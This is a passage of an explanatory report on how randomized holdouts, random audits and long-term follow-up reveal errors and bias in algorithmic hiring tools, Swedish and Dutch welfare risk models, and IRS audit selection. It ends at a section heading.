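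Suppose the bonus is based on a single yes-or-no trait, whether an applicant studied theatre, and 5% of 2,500 past interviewees did. A new theatre graduate would get a bonus of about 0.17, and everyone else would get about 0.01. A theatre graduate with a predicted chance of 10% would narrowly outrank a business graduate with a predicted chance of 25%. With four times as much data, both bonuses would halve.

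Each algorithm chose as many applicants from 2018 and early 2019 as the recruiters had, and updated its predictions after every 100 applications.

| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Women's share | Share of interviews that lead to a hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
| UCB | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

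Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The UCB algorithm had no diversity target, but it used race, ethnicity and gender as traits, so belonging to a small group could itself raise an applicant's bonus. An employer that used those traits could face a claim of disparate treatment under US law. When Li and colleagues removed them, the Black and Hispanic share of the algorithm's selections fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. They also forced the supervised model to match the mix of the applicant pool, and its estimated hiring rate dropped to about 10%. That quota applied to every batch of 100 applications, so the model had to pick minority applicants from each batch regardless of how strong they were.

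These results come from archival records, not a live trial. Neither algorithm was used to decide who got an interview, and many of the applicants the algorithms picked were never interviewed, so their outcomes are missing. Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways.

- They looked only at applicants whom the company did interview, and ranked them by the UCB score and by a model that imitates the recruiters. Of the people in the top half of the UCB ranking only, the company hired 17%. Of those in the top half of the recruiters' ranking only, it hired 6%.
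- They used inverse-probability weighting to estimate results for all the applicants that each algorithm picked, which gives the 32% and 27% in the table. Without a lottery, they had to estimate each applicant's chance of an interview, and the method then works only if recruiters had no useful information that the data lack. This is plausible, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw largely the same information.
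- They used the fact that the company assigned applications to recruiters at random. Some recruiters were much more lenient than others, so some borderline applicants got an interview only by luck. Of these, the company hired about 8.5% of those with high UCB scores and 6.3% of those with low ones.

The comparison of borderline applicants depends least on assumptions about what recruiters knew. Its gap of 2.2 percentage points is much smaller than the gap between 27% and 10%, and smaller than its standard error of roughly 3 points. The two results don't contradict each other, because borderline applicants are a special group, but the larger one relies more on the method's assumptions.

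The study also found no sign that either algorithm's choices improved over the 16 months, although learning is the main argument for exploration. Li and colleagues think the period was too short and the data too few. Each algorithm could also learn only from those of its picks whom recruiters had interviewed. If UCB picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it got five results, whereas a live trial would have supplied all 50.

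### Five live experiments

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the largest live trial, which varied who interviewed applicants at a recruitment company that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, a lottery sent 40,103 applications to an AI voice agent for interview and 13,557 to a human recruiter. Another 13,396 applicants could choose between the two. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the results of a language and reasoning test, then decided whether to make an offer.

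| Share of all applicants who | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| were still in the job after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

In a survey, 48% of the company's recruiters had predicted lower retention after AI interviews, and 13% had predicted higher. Retention rose instead, but only because more people started the job. In both groups, about 82% of starters stayed for the month, so the AI interviews seem to have led to more hires, who were about as likely to stay. The recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted and scored them more generously than their own. If that had let in weaker people, more of them would probably have left early, though a month is a short time to see this. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a revised version of the study, also found no decline in the hires'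 productivity.

Two other experiments, both on the recruitment platform micro1, tested whether the results of an AI interview help recruiters choose applicants (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025, *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, earlier titled *Better Together*). In one, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. A lottery then sent each applicant to a recruiter who saw the résumé and a keyword score, or to one who also saw a report on the AI interview. The recruiters shortlisted 140 people, and a hiring manager who did not know about the experiment interviewed them. The manager passed 46% of the applicants shortlisted with the report and 29% of the others. Given the margin of error, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

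In their other experiment, 34,493 people applied for one junior programming job. Of these, 25,536 were chosen by lottery and asked to take the AI interview first, but only a quarter did. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group, and the hiring manager passed 19 from the AI group and 12 from the other, a gap of 20 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. Aka and colleagues also calculated that having more applicants to choose from could account for up to 4.5 of the 20 points. Two of the study's four authors work at micro1, and Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at his partner company after his own trial, so it would be valuable for outsiders to replicate both studies.

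*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, Monash University, 2026) compared AI and human judgments of the same people. The researchers advertised three technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different kinds of interview. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters independently scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. About a year after they applied, 835 of these applicants could be found on LinkedIn. The AI scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a new job, who had gone from unemployment to work, and who held a senior post.

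Part of the explanation may be that the recruiters bunched their scores together and let the first answer influence their view of the rest. The AI tool also used only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the answers. Another possible reason is that the prediction partly fulfils itself. Over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the platform that supplies the tool, so some applicants may have been scored by the same tool at other employers. High scorers would then find jobs more easily even if they were no better at the work.

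In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) tested an algorithm that screens résumés for white-collar jobs. A lottery sent some of the applicants with high enough scores straight to an interview and left the rest to human screeners. Candidates whom the algorithm selected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer, and 18% more likely to accept it. Once hired, they were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Aka and colleagues note that the algorithm also gave more interviews to candidates with unconventional backgrounds.

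| Experiment | What the lottery changed | Who made the final decision | How far the outcomes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | AI or human interviewer | Recruiters, who knew which it was | One month in the job, plus productivity records for some hires |
| Aka and colleagues, recruiters' information | Whether the recruiter saw the AI report | A hiring manager who did not know the group | The final interview |
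| Aka and colleagues, whole process | Whether applicants had to take an AI interview | A hiring manager who did not know the group | The final interview, plus new jobs on LinkedIn after five months |
| Avery and colleagues | Type of interview (AI and recruiters scored the same recordings) | For the LinkedIn outcomes, whichever employers the applicants dealt with | About 12 months |
| Cowgill | Whether high-scoring applicants skipped human screening | The company's human interviewers | Productivity after hiring |

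No AI system made the final decision in any of these cases. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of 40 works on recruitment AI, found none establishing that AI can safely make final employment decisions.

### Better on average, but wrong about whom?

The live trials mostly test whether a hiring process gives better results on average with AI than without it. An employer needs to know this when deciding whether to buy a system, but a rejected applicant would instead want to know whether the system turns away people who would have done well.

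Suppose recruiters choose 100 people, of whom 70 do well, and an AI system chooses 100, of whom 75 do well. The system does better in the trial, but it could still be rejecting every applicant who has taken two years off work, including many who would have done as well as anyone it chose. If the recruiters also avoid such applicants, the trial cannot reveal the mistake, which is the usual weakness of a bypass.

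To find a system's mistaken rejections, an employer has to override it for a random sample of the people it rejected. None of the five experiments did so. In Jabarian and Henkel's trial, the AI agent rejected nobody, because recruiters made all the decisions. Cowgill's trial gave interviews to people whom the algorithm selected but human screeners would have rejected, so it exposed the screeners' mistaken rejections but not the algorithm's.

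The micro1 experiment on recruiters' information comes closer, because recruiters who didn't see the AI report unknowingly shortlisted many people the AI had rated as weak. Aka and colleagues report that the hiring manager passed about 54% of finalists with good AI skill ratings, whichever recruiter had chosen them. Combined with the overall pass rate, this implies that the manager also passed between a sixth and a third of finalists with poorer ratings. The ratings therefore helped predict the manager's decisions, but a recruiter who followed them strictly would have turned away some people the manager wanted. The finalists with poorer ratings had unusually strong résumés, so their pass rate doesn't apply to everyone with a poor rating.

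Another partial solution is to track what happens to rejected applicants elsewhere. Avery and colleagues looked up low scorers as well as high scorers, so their data cover the full range of scores, as the Air Forces' data did. But only 40% of the people they invited to a recorded interview completed it, so the other 60% have no score. At micro1, 21% of those who failed the AI interview reported a new job on LinkedIn within five months, compared with 23% of those who passed. This is a crude measure, since a new job on LinkedIn may reflect how hard someone was looking for work rather than how well they would do it.

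The archival data provide weak evidence that conventional screening models make such mistakes. Li and colleagues compared interviewed applicants whom only the UCB algorithm ranked in its top half with those whom only the supervised model did. The company had hired 11% of the first group and 8% of the second. The supervised model would thus have passed over people who were at least about as likely to succeed as some of those it ranked higher.

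Some systems treat missing outcomes as bad ones. According to Li and colleagues, a common way to train a hiring model is to label everyone who never got an interview as someone the company would not have hired. The model is then trained as if every past rejection was correct.

### What a draw from the rejected pile would cost

Suppose a vendor's models mark 1.75 million applications "not recommended" in a year. The vendor and its clients pick 1% of these at random and interview all 17,500 applicants, using interviewers who don't know about the random selection. If the employers hire 5% of them, about 880 people start work and produce a performance record.

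The first result, the hiring rate, arrives within weeks. With 17,500 interviews, the margin of error on a 5% hiring rate is about 0.3 percentage points. If employers hire 10% of recommended applicants but 5% of the comparison group after the same kind of interview, the model is clearly finding something that interviewers also value. But this tests only whether the model agrees with the interviewers, who may share its mistakes.

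Measuring performance on the job takes longer and gives less precise results. If about 20% of new hires normally leave within a year, 880 hires are enough to detect a difference of about 4 percentage points in that rate between these hires and the much larger group of ordinary hires. For a group that makes up a tenth of the 880, the smallest detectable difference is about 12 points.

The draw can also be used to estimate how many suitable people the models reject. If 80% of the 880 stay for a year, that is about 700 successful hires. Each represents 100 applications, so about 70,000 of the 1.75 million would have led to a hire who stayed, with a margin of error of about 5,000. This is an estimate of how many rejected applications came from people who could have done the job, not of how many workers the employers lost, because they do not have 70,000 extra vacancies.

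Interviews are likely to be one of the largest costs. At one hour and \$60 each, 17,500 interviews would cost \$1.05 million, or about \$1,200 per performance record, and would take ten recruiters roughly a year. If 100 employers shared the work, each would conduct 175 interviews and make about nine hires. An employer could manage that, but would learn almost nothing without the others' results.

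As in any holdout, weak hires add to the cost only if the model was right. If 30% of the hires from the draw left within a year instead of 20%, and each early departure cost \$15,000, the 88 extra departures would cost about \$1.3 million.

Even this draw would be less complete than the Air Forces' experiment, because the interviewers turn down about 16,600 of the 17,500 and nobody learns how those people would have performed. An employer could find out only by hiring some people at random without requiring them to pass an interview. That would lead to far more weak hires, and few managers would accept it.

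### Job performance as a yardstick

A performance record is usually a supervisor's rating, and supervisors disagree. If two supervisors' ratings of the same worker have a correlation of 0.5, half the variation in ratings has nothing to do with how well people work. Detecting a given difference in true performance then takes twice as many hires. With 880 hires from the draw, the smallest detectable difference rises from 0.09 to 0.13 standard deviations. That is still good enough for most purposes, but the ratings would be useless to a single employer with nine hires.

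If managers underrate workers over fifty, a holdout of any size will seem to confirm a model that rejects applicants over fifty. Li and colleagues note that hiring decisions and performance evaluations both depend on managers' discretion. They therefore interpret their results as showing whether an algorithm can help a company meet its own standards, not whether those standards are good.

Performance ratings are also often missing. Of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the first two years of the Fortune 500 company's data, only 296 had one. In a sample of 180 rated workers, those the recruiters would have been most likely to interview were less likely to get the top rating. This counts against the recruiters' judgment, but the sample is too small and unusual to settle much.

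Retention is easier to record than performance and harder for a supervisor to distort, but it is also harder to interpret. In Jabarian and Henkel's trial, about 59% of the people who left had resigned, mostly to take another job, study or look after family. Good workers may be more likely than poor ones to get a better offer, so an employer that treats every early departure as a bad hire could train its model to avoid the best applicants. Counting only dismissals avoids this problem but leaves fewer cases to analyse.

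Direct measures of work would be better where they exist. But *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* points out that even in Jabarian and Henkel's large trial, only some hires had performance records. The three performance measures covered different sets of workers and months, and the trial found no significant difference between the groups on any of them. A large drop in productivity after AI interviews is therefore unlikely among the workers with records, but the trial doesn't show how the other hires performed.

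## Random sample checks in welfare and tax enforcement

In a random sample check, a benefit agency selects some claims at random, whatever their risk score, and checks them. This is the enforcement version of a holdout. The agency only has to check a claim to learn whether it was correct, while an employer has to hire a rejected applicant to learn how she would have done.

Suppose a model flags 300 women and 200 men out of 100,000 claimants of each sex, and inspectors find mistakes in 40% of the flagged claims for both. Women may make more mistakes than men, in which case the model reflects a real difference. Or both sexes may make mistakes equally often, and the model flags more women for no good reason. The flagged cases fit both explanations. A random sample of all claims distinguishes between them because it measures how often each sex makes mistakes, including among the 99.75% of claimants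 the model didn't flag.

### Parental benefits in Sweden

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency pays parents who miss work to care for a sick child. It used a machine-learning model to score their applications and sent the riskiest to investigators. In 2017 the agency also selected some applications at random, and the inspectorate that supervises it, the ISF, used the results in a 2018 report on equal treatment. The agency later refused to give journalists the data, but the ISF released it. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the data with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and describes the analysis in *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*.

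The data cover 6,129 people who were investigated. The agency drew 1,047 of them at random, and the model selected the other 5,082. The table compares how the model treated different groups.

| Groups compared | Relative chance of selection by the model | Relative chance of selection for people who made no mistake | Relative share of selected people who had made a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
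| Foreign and Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a university degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below and above the median | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The second and third columns look like separate findings but are nearly the same one. If the model selects a share $s$ of a group, a share $v$ of those selected made a mistake, and a share $b$ of the whole group made one, the chance of selection for someone who made no mistake is

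$$\frac{s\,(1-v)}{1-b}$$

The model selected about one applicant in 200, and $s$ differed between groups much more than the other terms, so the third column mostly repeats the second.

The evidence is strongest for women. In the random sample they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them over 1.5 times as often and was wrong about them slightly more often. In a random sample that the agency used for its fraud estimates, 20.2% of applications had at least one wrongly paid day. At that overall rate, if women made mistakes 1.5 times as often as men, the rates would be about 24% for women and 16% for men. A sample of 460 men and 587 women, like this one, would detect that gap about nine times in ten, but it could easily miss a gap of three or four percentage points.

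Whether the model was fair to the other groups depends on the definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports compared each group's share of the people who made mistakes in the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. People with a foreign background, a low income or no degree were over-represented among those selected, but their selections were correct more often than everyone else's. The agency could argue that a model meant to find the riskiest half a percent of applicants need not match the average of the whole population, since a group with an ordinary average may still include many of the most extreme cases. That argument doesn't work for women, whose selected applications contained mistakes less often than men's.

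The random sample also gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes the model leaves unflagged. About 978,000 applications came in that year. If 20.2% of them contained a mistake, roughly 197,000 applications were affected. The model selected 5,082 people, so even if it had been right every time, over 97% of the mistakes would have gone unflagged. The model isn't at fault for this, because no agency could investigate 197,000 parents.

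The agency rejected the ISF's conclusion and questioned whether its tests were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment". It later designed its own test. A group fails the first step if its share of the people the model selects is double or half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. If women made up half of all applicants, they could therefore make up almost 80% of those investigated and still pass. Groups that fail go on to a second step, which compares their share of the selected people with their share of the mistakes found among those people. This step doesn't use the random sample. If investigators find mistakes about equally often among the selected people in each group, every group passes, however unevenly the model selects them. When Lighthouse Reports applied the test to the 2017 data, only the education comparison failed the first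 step, and every group passed the second.

The agency now mainly objects that an investigation is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It told Computer Weekly in 2024 that people entitled to a benefit would get it whether or not the model flagged them. Investigators may well correct most of the model's mistakes, but while an investigation lasts, it can leave a family short of money for food or rent. The agency also refused to explain why it had created an equal-treatment test for something it did not consider a disadvantage.

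Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has run a similar analysis of a machine-learning system that vets Universal Credit payments. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the department's February 2024 assessment found statistically significant disparities in both referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the assessment through a freedom of information request. Statistically significant disparities can be small. If a department compares two groups of 57,000 claims and about 10% of each are wrong, a gap of half a percentage point will usually be significant. Determining whether the model exaggerates differences between groups also requires comparing their referral rates with their error rates in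 a random sample. In July 2025 civil rights groups were still criticizing the department for a lack of transparency about its use of AI.

### Student grants in the Netherlands

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it scored every recipient's risk of claiming the grant while living with their parents. The score added up fixed weights for a student's type of education, age and distance from the parental address, without machine learning or other AI. Office staff used the scores to help choose which students to visit at home.

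DUO also drew random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report DUO commissioned from the European non-profit Algorithm Audit, compares the results with those of risk-selected checks. The rate of unlawful use was 3.6% in the 2014 random sample and 3.8% in the 2017 one, compared with 38.9% in the risk-selected checks of 2014 and 35.3% in those of 2019. The random samples were needed to show that the agency's process was about ten times as good as chance at finding unlawful use.

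Those percentages come to only about 14 unlawful cases in the first sample and 11 in the second. That is enough to show that the process as a whole beats chance, but not to test each of its parts. If an age criterion has five categories, the 25 cases from both samples average only five per category. Even if the samples are pooled and split into two equal halves, a test will usually detect a difference in unlawful rates only if it is at least as large as about 1.7% in one half and 5.7% in the other.

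Distance from the parents' address was still a statistically significant signal, because students registered less than 1 kilometre, 2 to 5 kilometres or more than 50 kilometres away differed sharply from the rest. Age was not significant. Type of education was significant in 2014 but not in 2017, which Algorithm Audit considered too inconsistent a basis for profiling people. It also found no support for using DUO's six risk categories instead of just high and low. Age and education may still be related to unlawful use, and Algorithm Audit notes that a larger sample might change the result. But DUO had used both criteria on the whole student population for over ten years without good evidence for either.

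The high hit rate reflects how staff chose whom to visit as well as the risk score. In 2014, students registered at the same address as their parents had an average risk score 3.7 times the overall average, but were 8.3 times as likely as the average student to get a home visit. For those up to a kilometre away, the figures were 3.0 and 6.8. Staff had instructions to look for young students living near their parents or with relatives, which probably explains the difference. Distance therefore affected both the score and the selection for visits.

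The random samples also did not cover migration background, the issue that caused the scandal. In 2023 journalists reported that 367 of the 376 students whom lawyers had helped in these cases had a migration background. These students were not a random sample, since students who hire a lawyer may differ from those who simply repay the money. DUO had no data on migration background and needed aggregate figures from Statistics Netherlands, which were not yet available for the February 2024 report.

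The figures showed that the score had classed students with a non-European migration background as high risk more often than other students. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how three apparently neutral criteria led to unequal treatment that went unnoticed for more than ten years, during which over 350,000 students received a score. In 2024 the education minister apologized on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination and announced a €61 million compensation plan.

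This finding needed no random checks, because it compares how often each group received a high-risk score, not how often each group broke the rules. But the random samples are relevant to whether the practice could be justified. Holstege and colleagues explain that EU law can permit a neutral rule that disadvantages one group if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. An age criterion is hard to justify as necessary when 680 random checks have produced no evidence that it works.

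Holstege and colleagues also tested a way to look for such problems without data on origin. Their program repeatedly splits students into clusters to find those the score treats most differently, then tests the differences on students set aside at the start. The cluster with the most high-risk labels contained many vocational students, students living near their parents, and students aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50, which matched the groups in the official statistics. The method can help an agency decide where to look, but a cluster with many high-risk labels may also have many unlawful claims, and the agency would again need random checks to determine whether it does.

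### A wrong prediction or a wrong target

A model can treat a group badly because its predictions are inaccurate or because it predicts the wrong thing, as the American healthcare algorithm did when it predicted costs instead of need. These faults need different repairs, and flagged cases alone are not enough to tell them apart. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) distinguished them using 71,878 audits of tax returns for 2010 to 2014, which the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had selected at random.

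The researchers began with the ordinary audits, about 780,000 among 148 million returns for 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. Weighting each return by this probability gave a gap in audit rates of 0.81 percentage points between Black and other taxpayers, while fitting a straight line between the probability and the audit rate gave 1.34. The first figure should be too low and the second too high, which they confirmed with North Carolina voter records that include race. Black taxpayers were therefore between 2.9 and 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited.

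Most of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Using the lower of the two methods, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of the others. To see whether this simply reflected who owed more, the researchers needed the audit rate for people of each group who had underreported the same amount. Bayes' rule gives it:

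$$\Pr(\text{audit}\mid\text{group, amount})=\frac{\Pr(\text{amount}\mid\text{audit, group})\;\Pr(\text{audit}\mid\text{group})}{\Pr(\text{amount}\mid\text{group})}$$

The audit rate among people in a group who owe over a given amount equals the group's overall audit rate times the share of audited people who owe that much, divided by the share of the whole group who owe that much. Ordinary audit records supply the first two numbers, but only random audits can supply the third. For example, if the IRS audits 3% of a group, and 20% of the audited people and 10% of the whole group owe over \$5,000, then it audits 6% of the people in that group who owe over \$5,000. At every level of underreporting, Black claimants were audited more often than other claimants.

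The researchers then treated the randomly audited claimants as a small population whose true tax was known and compared four rules for choosing whom to audit. Two of the rules rank people by how much they overclaimed in refundable tax credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. This target is close to the stated aim of the IRS program that selects most of these audits. The other two rank people by all the tax they underreported. For each target, one rule uses a model's predictions and the other uses the true amounts, which no agency could know in advance.

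| What the rule ranks people by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| Credit overclaims, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | \$5,952 |
| Credit overclaims, true | 2.31% | 1.23% | \$9,595 |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | \$10,164 |
| All underreported tax, true | 0.74% | 1.63% | \$22,578 |

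Weak prediction explains some of the gap, but the choice of target is the larger cause. With credits as the target, using the true amounts instead of predicted ones shrinks the gap from about 1.8 percentage points to 1.1. Changing the target reverses the gap, whether the amounts are predicted or true.

The two targets select different people. Credit overclaims often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and these errors are more common on Black claimants' returns (about 27% against 16%). The largest amounts of unpaid tax come mostly from business owners, disproportionately not Black, who hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the credit. A target limited to credits gives these people low priority because it counts only the overclaimed credit, which has a maximum, and leaves out the tax on their hidden income, which can be much larger.

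This doesn't show that the IRS should switch, because the audits it would switch to cost more. Auditing a return with substantial business income costs the agency about \$370, against \$23 for other returns with this credit. Switching would increase the share of business-income returns from 3% to 93% of these audits, raising the average cost from about \$33 to \$345. Each audit would detect about \$4,200 more, well above the extra \$310 it would cost. But on a fixed budget the IRS could carry out only a tenth as many audits, and would detect less in total unless the new audits found about \$60,000 on average. The IRS can use random audits to estimate the financial effect of choosing each target, but whether to pursue wrongly claimed children or hidden business income is a policy decision.

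### The shrinking random audit program

The random audits come from the IRS's National Research Program, which sorts tax returns into groups, for instance by income and self-employment, and picks returns at random from each group. *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, shows how much the program has shrunk.

| Tax year | Returns in the sample | How the IRS chose them |
|---|---|---|
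| 2001 | 45,000 | Lots within groups |
| 2007 to 2014 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year | Lots within groups |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Only cases needed to estimate improper payments |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year | Lots within groups, in a new design |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half in the old way, half with AI models |
| 2020 | 1,500 | Lots within groups formed with AI models |
| 2021 | 4,000 | 1,500 as in 2020, and 2,500 for a likely large tax change |

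The IRS attributes the cut to declining resources, and in 2024 its officials expected the sample to stay at about 4,000. In the 2021 design, only 1,500 of the 4,000 returns came from a draw in which every taxpayer had a chance of selection. The IRS picked the other 2,500 because its models predicted a large change in tax, so those returns alone cannot represent taxpayers for whom the models predicted little change. Henderson and colleagues try to use a single adaptive sample both to represent all taxpayers and to find returns with large changes in tax.

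The redesign may produce better information about high earners, but it produces much less about the people in Elzayn and colleagues' study. The program used to include over 2,500 returns a year with the Earned Income Tax Credit and now includes fewer than 500. Five years of the old program gave at least 12,500 such returns, while five years of the new one would give fewer than 2,500. Leaving aside the sampling weights, the 1.45% audit rate used in the simulations would select about 180 returns from the old sample and about 36 from the new one, too few to say much about race.

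Staff cuts have since made random audits harder to carry out. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that the number of IRS examination and collection employees fell from 27,217 in the autumn of 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026. In March 2026 GAO reported officials' concern that fewer audits of all kinds might leave the agency without the outcome data to train new models or retrain old ones. As far as outsiders can tell, the random research has not stopped altogether. Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, whose author started an IRS research program that uses machine learning to find underreported tax, describes the research as still in force, but the estimates that depend on it are late.

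### Random selection does not make the inspection accurate

A lottery decides whom an agency checks. It does nothing about what the inspector overlooks or how the agency labels what she finds.

The IRS estimates that its examiners miss nearly half of individual underreporting even in the research audits. It compares examiners with one another, estimates what the best of them would have found, and raises the total to match. For 2014 to 2016, this raised the estimate from \$145 billion a year to \$278 billion. The adjustment could be too low, because all examiners may miss the same kinds of underreporting, or too high, because some may report errors that aren't there. For income from one-person businesses, it more than doubles the estimate, from \$34 billion to \$80 billion. If claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit hide business income equally well, the simulations understate how much tax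 the credit-based target leaves uncollected.

In Sweden, the difficulty is telling fraud from honest mistakes. The agency says that parents wrongly receive 1.3 billion kronor a year in this benefit and that 800 million of it is deliberate fraud. Both figures are based on random checks, but the caseworkers recorded only which days were wrong, not why. The agency then counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, which classed nearly a quarter of applications with mistakes as fraudulent. When Lighthouse Reports recalculated with a threshold of four days, the share fell to just over 6%. The agency would not explain why it chose two.

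Court records suggest less fraud, though they are an imperfect test because intent is hard to prove. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds in this benefit and reported 1,686 of them to the police. The next year prosecutors recorded an outcome in 1,054 cases, of which 249 ended in a conviction or a plea bargain. A sound random sample can therefore produce a doubtful headline figure, and this figure helped the agency win new powers.

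### What the checks cost and who bears it

DUO's figures allow a rough estimate of the repayments and staff time lost to random checks. In 2014 DUO needed about 28 random checks to find one unlawful grant, but fewer than three risk-selected checks. If it had used its 387 random checks on high-risk students and kept the same hit rate, it would have found about 150 cases instead of 14, and so could have collected repayments from about 136 more. If each check takes five hours, including paperwork, the sample also took about 1,900 hours, or a year of one inspector's time.

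The checks also burdened the 373 students who had done nothing wrong but still had to prove where they lived. The burden can be worse for low-income Americans. About two-thirds of audits of Earned Income Tax Credit claimants take place before the refund arrives, so families wait for their money, and claimants who don't answer the audit letter usually lose the credit. Research audits are also more thorough than ordinary ones, and examiners go through the return almost line by line.

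Risk-based checks burden innocent people too. In 2014, six in ten of DUO's risk-selected checks found nothing unlawful. Random selection spreads the burden evenly (a student's chance of being drawn that year was roughly one in 500), whereas a risk score puts it on the same kinds of people every year. An agency that runs no random checks spares a few hundred people an inspection, but it may keep inspecting thousands of others for a bad reason.

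DUO's sample was too small for what the agency needed. To detect a difference between rates of unlawful use of 3% in one half of students and 5% in the other, it would have needed about 3,000 random checks. These would have involved about 2,900 innocent students and taken one inspector eight years. Spread over the eleven years in which DUO used the score, that is around 270 checks a year. This seems a modest burden for finding out whether a criterion applied to 350,000 people has any basis, particularly compared with €61 million in compensation.

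### Years between a result and a change

In all three countries, the checks took far less time than the response to them. DUO drew its first random sample in 2014, and Algorithm Audit used it to test the criteria in 2024. Algorithm Audit found no sign that DUO had studied possible bias in the profile between those years. In 2019, after a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO did ask whether the score discriminated directly. It correctly concluded that migration background was not one of the criteria, but apparently didn't ask whether the criteria could discriminate indirectly. The criteria had been public since 2012, and Algorithm Audit found no evidence that parliament, the ministry, government auditors, lawyers or journalists had warned DUO about them before the scandal.

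In the United States, the IRS published its estimate of unpaid tax for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. It needs time to receive the returns, select and complete the audits, and check the data. Its projection for 2021 generally assumes that people comply as they did in 2014 to 2016, so it would not reflect a change in behaviour after 2016.

The Swedish inspectorate reported in 2018, only one year after the checks, that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". The agency kept using a risk model for another seven years. Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet published their findings in November 2024. IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, opened an inspection in June 2025, and its letter to the agency (*Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*) cites the Lighthouse article. The agency withdrew the model around the end of July. IMY closed the case on 18 November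 without deciding whether the model had been lawful, because there was no longer anything to inspect (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the model so that it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI regulation. It did not attribute the decision to the random checks. It had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now report absences to it directly. The agency can therefore check whether a parent missed work on the day she claimed, and has less need to guess from her personal characteristics.

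## Following people for years after an algorithmic decision

A benefit agency that checks a claim at random learns within weeks whether it was correct, but it takes years to learn whether a child whose family nobody investigated came to harm, or whether a jobseeker sent on a course still has work. Researchers find out by following people through surveys or administrative records until the outcome has had time to appear.

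### Logs, links and a comparison group

The organization needs to set up logging before the first decision, because nobody can reconstruct years later what a system recommended. For each case, it needs to log the score, the recommendation, the human's decision and the model version. Without the human's decision, researchers can't tell bad advice from good advice that staff ignored, and if the version is missing, they may unknowingly average the results of several models. It also helps to record the model's inputs and whether anyone looked at the score.

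In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills describe a Colorado trial of a child-protection tool. In an early draft, which included 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings, the tool appeared to slightly weaken the link between a child's score and the chance of an investigation. Notes from the meetings confirmed that staff there had not consulted the tool. When the researchers removed these children from the sample, the apparent effect disappeared.

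The organization also needs a lawful way to link its log to later records of earnings, health or benefits, which other organizations usually hold. In Colorado, the state's hospital association held the health records. The researchers matched children to these records by full name, date of birth and gender, and nearly every match had a probability of at least 95%. They used records from the whole state because families move, and about 14% of the hospital visits they found took place outside the county.

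Finally, follow-up needs a comparison group with similar prospects. Suppose an algorithm fills 500 places on a training course from 1,000 jobseekers. Half have good prospects, and 70% of them would be in work five years later without the course. The other half have poor prospects, and only 30% of them would. The algorithm gives 400 places to people with good prospects and 100 to the rest. Even if the course has no effect, 62% of those who took it will be in work five years later, against 38% of those who did not. A ministry that compared the two groups would attribute the 24-point difference to the course, although it came entirely from the selection.

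In child protection, the error is in the opposite direction. Investigators who use a good tool visit the children in most danger, so those children may later have more injuries than children nobody visited, even if the visits help. Random assignment corrects both errors, but longer follow-up doesn't.

### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

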